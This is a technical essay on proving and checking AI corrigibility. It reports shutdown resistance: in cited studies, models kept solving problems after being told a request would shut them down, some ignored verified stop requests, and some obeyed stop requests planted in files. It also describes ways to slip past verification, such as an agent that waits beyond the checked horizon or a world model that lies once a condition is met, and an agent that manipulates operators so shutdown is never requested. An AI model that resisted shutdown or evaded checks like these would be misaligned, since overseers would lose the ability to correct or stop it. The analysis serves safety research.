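The theorem assumes that spawned agents inherit the five utilities. Spawn copies them by definition, so the proof doesn't show that the assistant would choose to pass them on. The proof also counts only the assistant's own failures, but a spawned agent has its own learning and planning errors, which add further chances of failure. If a robot assembles a helper from spare parts, that counts as spawning only if the model represents it that way and the people who approve the robot's actions recognise it as such.

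### No program can check every agent

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities after the agent is in use. Nayebi shows that no program can correctly decide, for every modified agent and its environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

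To see the connection, take any program P and build a robot that repeats this code:

```
run P for one more step
if P has halted: take the button's battery
otherwise: stand still
```

The robot takes the battery if and only if P eventually halts. We could therefore use a checker that worked for every robot to determine whether P halts, for every P, which is impossible. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can use existing oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems.

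We can still prove a guarantee for one fixed design. If a robot's whole program is "stand still", we can prove in one line that it never takes the battery. The proof of the relay theorem is also valid, even though it covers infinitely many planners and world models. The result rules out a single method that always gives an answer, is always right and works for every agent. A checker can avoid the problem by accepting only agents that come with a proof it can verify. It will reject some safe agents, but it will never accept an unsafe one if the proof's assumptions hold.

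Undecidability doesn't rule out a generic guarantee either, but it can limit our ability to check whether a model meets the interface. Someone could build a world model that runs P, predicts accurately until P halts, and then predicts that taking the battery is harmless. No general method can detect every such model, so the interface should admit only kinds of model we can check, such as finite tables or programs with a fixed time limit.

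Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict agents in this way. That seems right for agents that attackers have modified, but a designer can still restrict what an agent may build. A robot that is allowed to build any helper can't always tell whether the helper is safe. If it is only allowed to make exact copies of one verified helper, it just has to check that each copy's code and parts match the original's.

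### Checking a limited number of steps

The question becomes decidable if we ask only about the next H steps and each step is certain to finish. For a finite agent and environment, a program can then check every possible sequence of events for a violation. With two possible outcomes per step, ten steps give 1,024 sequences, but a hundred give about 10³⁰, so checking many steps requires a shortcut, such as merging sequences that lead to the same state.

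Nayebi proposes sampling instead, and claims that it can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is zero. The procedure in the proof simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and classifies the agent as safe if the average violation rate is below a quarter.

That test doesn't establish what the definition requires. An agent that takes the battery in one run out of ten would usually pass. With the number of runs in the proof, a pass rules out only violation rates of 75% or more, and further runs could lower that threshold to just above 25%. In a stricter test without the noise, 3,000 runs with no violation would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% in the simulated environment, but no number of such runs can show that the rate is exactly zero.

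A robot that waits until step H + 1 to take the battery passes an exhaustive check of the first H steps. Inspectors could repeat the check every few steps, each time starting from the robot's current state and looking H steps ahead. They would find the violation before it happened if the simulation was accurate, and they could prevent it if they still had a way to stop the robot.

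## Judging whether a real system meets the interface

Every generic guarantee begins "if M meets I", so before using one on a real agent, an assessor has to find M in that agent and show that it meets I. Four checks cover most of this:

- **Is there a separate world model?** Try replacing it with a hand-written model in which working earns nothing. If nobody can find a part to replace, or the agent carries on working anyway, the proof has nothing to apply to.
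- **Does the planner reach the model only through the interface?** List everything the planner reads, including the model's internal numbers and any memory the two share.
- **Is the stop variable grounded?** Compare predicted stop signals with real ones, and ask what else could make the variable true. A proof of preservation also needs tests of the actions that could disable the button.
- **Does the proof survive further training?** Find out which parts training changes, and whether the proof assumes that they stay fixed.

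The relay that cuts power to the motors needs none of these checks, since its proof relies only on a timer and some wiring. For proofs about planners, a component's name is weak evidence that it meets the interface. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

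### A learner with its own world model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, a reinforcement learner that looks like a good candidate for meeting the interface. It has three neural networks: a world model that predicts the outcomes of actions, a critic that estimates how valuable those outcomes are, and an actor that chooses actions. The actor learns entirely from futures that the world model predicts.

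Once trained, though, the actor picks each action directly, without looking ahead, so changing the model's predicted rewards has no effect until the actor trains again. To delete the stop from its plans, engineers have to edit the predicted futures before the actor learns from them.

DreamerV3's actor also bypasses the interface, because it reads the model's internal state. The path theorem covers planners that find the best policy, and the theorem from the planner's type covers imperfect planners that work with any state format. The actor is an imperfect planner that works with only one format, so neither theorem applies to it.

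The nearest thing to a stop variable is a continuation flag c, which the model predicts at each step. It is 1 while a run of the task continues and 0 when the run ends. In simplified form, the actor tries to maximise

return = reward now + 0.997 × c × return from the next step

Once c is 0, later rewards don't count, just as a stopped battery robot earns nothing. If the battery robot had an endless job, this discount, and one possible press after step 1, taking the battery for 6 would be worthwhile whenever the press probability was above about 0.0012. Limiting predicted futures to 16 steps doesn't prevent this, because the critic estimates the rewards beyond them.

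The flag turns 0 whenever a run ends, for example when a player dies in a game, so it does not track a button. Engineers could add an output trained only on the stop signal. They could also hold c at 1 in the predicted futures, which would resemble Holtman's method. But the recorded runs end when the flag turns 0, so the model would have no data on what happens afterward.

Further training is also a problem, because a generic guarantee covers changes to the world model only if the planner stays the same, and here all three networks learn at the same time.

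### Policies that live inside the world model

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a later version that puts the policy inside the world model's network. The policy can read everything in that network, but the rest of the network can't read the policy's part. The current task can therefore affect the predictions only through the actions, so an assessor can test the world model by itself.

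The world model also stays frozen while reinforcement learning improves the policy, so accuracy tests from before that stage remain valid. Unfortunately, a generic guarantee covers the reverse case, where the planner is fixed and the model changes. The training data is another limitation. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, Dreamer 4's model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. A robot trained this way would have no data on removing the battery unless somebody had recorded it.

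Robot designers also combine prediction and action in other ways. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes a design in which a video model generates a possible future and a second network works out the actions that would bring it about. The design has two modules, but they aren't divided where these proofs require, because the video model has already picked a future before the second network does anything. In *iWAM* (2026), the network that chooses actions reads the video model's intermediate activations, and the system never generates a future, so there is no predicted state in which to check whether the button is down.

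### Language-model agents

*Reinforcement Learning* notes that in a language model, the policy and the world model are the same model. The same weights predict what a command will do and choose the next command. *Model What Matters* (2026) describes recent methods that train both abilities in one process. Its own method trains the model to predict only the feedback that helps with later decisions. If the training tasks never involve a stop request, this method is unlikely to train the model to predict one.

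An agent of this kind fails all four checks. Nobody can replace its world model or restrict what its planner reads, and any update to the weights may change both its predictions and its choices. The stop request is usually a line of text, which might come from an operator or from a file the agent opens.

Engineers could create the missing boundary by writing an ordinary planning program that uses the language model only to predict what would happen after each action. Proofs about planners could then apply. A generic proof of indifference would hold even if the language model's predictions were slanted, but preservation would still require correct predictions about the button. The agent would also lose any skill at choosing actions that the language model had learned.

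### Recovering a model from behaviour

It might seem possible to extract the world model instead, using the theorem that Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. The agent accepts goals with up to n stages. On each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

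|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The procedure offers the agent pairs of goals. Suppose an action has some outcome with probability 0.3. The agent must take that action ten times, and it chooses in advance whether its goal is to get the outcome at most k times or more than k times. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 3. The switch between 2 and 3 out of ten shows that the probability is about 0.3.

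With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times P, so the agent may have learned nothing about a rare button failure. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned any of these probabilities. A policy that is optimal for a single reward contains only part of the information about its environment, according to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026).

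An outside algorithm computes P̂ from the agent's choices, and the agent never consults it. Deleting the stop button from P̂ would therefore leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, just as erasing a street from a map drawn from a taxi driver's routes wouldn't stop the driver from using that street. Richens and colleagues are clear that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

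P̂ also estimates the real environment, but an assessor may want to know what the agent predicts. The same procedure recovers the agent's predictions if it acts almost optimally according to its own world model, but this assumes that the agent has a world model.

Shutdown fits the theorem's premises poorly. If a robot can't leave its off state, its environment falls outside the theorem, though the paper does not discuss this case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other restrictions by letting the agent act randomly and see only part of its environment. The goals still have to refer to the environment's true states. If they refer only to observations, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. An agent that is good at getting certain readings from a stop signal may therefore have no model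 of the button behind it.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents are general enough for the original theorem. They prove that a simple kind of imperfect agent will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. At n = 100, this reduced the error bound in their experiment from 5.31% to 0.67%. In a maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often went round in circles when the task used a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

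However, the certification requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. To certify what the agent has learned about taking the battery, the assessor must already know what taking the battery does. Lu and colleagues also show that where an agent performs badly, it is possible to construct a wrong model in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal.

World models recovered from agents may still be useful for audits. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts one from an agent's learned estimates of long-term value and suggests building auditing tools on such models. Auditors might use such a tool to discover that an agent treats the battery as a spare part. The method does not yet cover agents that see only part of their environment.

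### How language models respond to stop requests

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

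A follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to conflicting instructions. Clearer instructions removed it completely in the three models the team tested, though the team does not claim this would work everywhere. Thorstad adds that the resistance also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

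ShutdownMod, the much larger test described earlier, dates from October 2026. Biyani and colleagues used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of stop request at ten points in each. The model could stop, postpone or refuse, and in a smaller set of runs it had no way to check the request's signature. They also hid stop requests in files and query results that the model read during its work, where the correct response was to ignore them. These are the results for terminal tasks:

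| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

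Without a signature to check, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed genuine requests most often, but they also stopped for many planted requests that no operator had sent, which is what an ungrounded stop variable looks like in practice. Several of the tested models already have successors, so the rates may not hold for the newest ones.

Fable 5 had no failures in 3,000 tests, but those tests used only 50 tasks. If we count tasks instead of tests, no failures in 50 is consistent with failures in up to about 6% of similar tasks. Fable 5 also registered a stop in only 93.9% of the tests. In the rest it neither registered a stop nor continued the task, and whether that counts as stopping depends on what the surrounding software does with such a reply.

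### What a refusal means for the theorem

A counterexample to the theorem "if M meets I, then the agent has P" would be an agent that lacks P even though its world model meets I. Qwen lacks the property of response when it refuses a verified request, but this doesn't refute the theorem because Qwen has no separate world model that could meet I. Fable 5's good record doesn't support the theorem either, because the proof doesn't explain it.

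ShutdownMod measures what a model does when the model itself decides whether to stop. An operator could bring Qwen's 11.7% rate down to zero without changing its weights by putting the one-line response check in the software around it. The test rates are most informative where no such check exists, or where the agent might bypass it.

Compliance tests can also miss the failure that matters most here, which is an agent keeping the shutdown signal from arriving. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The original battery robot with the one-line check would too, because it takes the battery and the signal never arrives.
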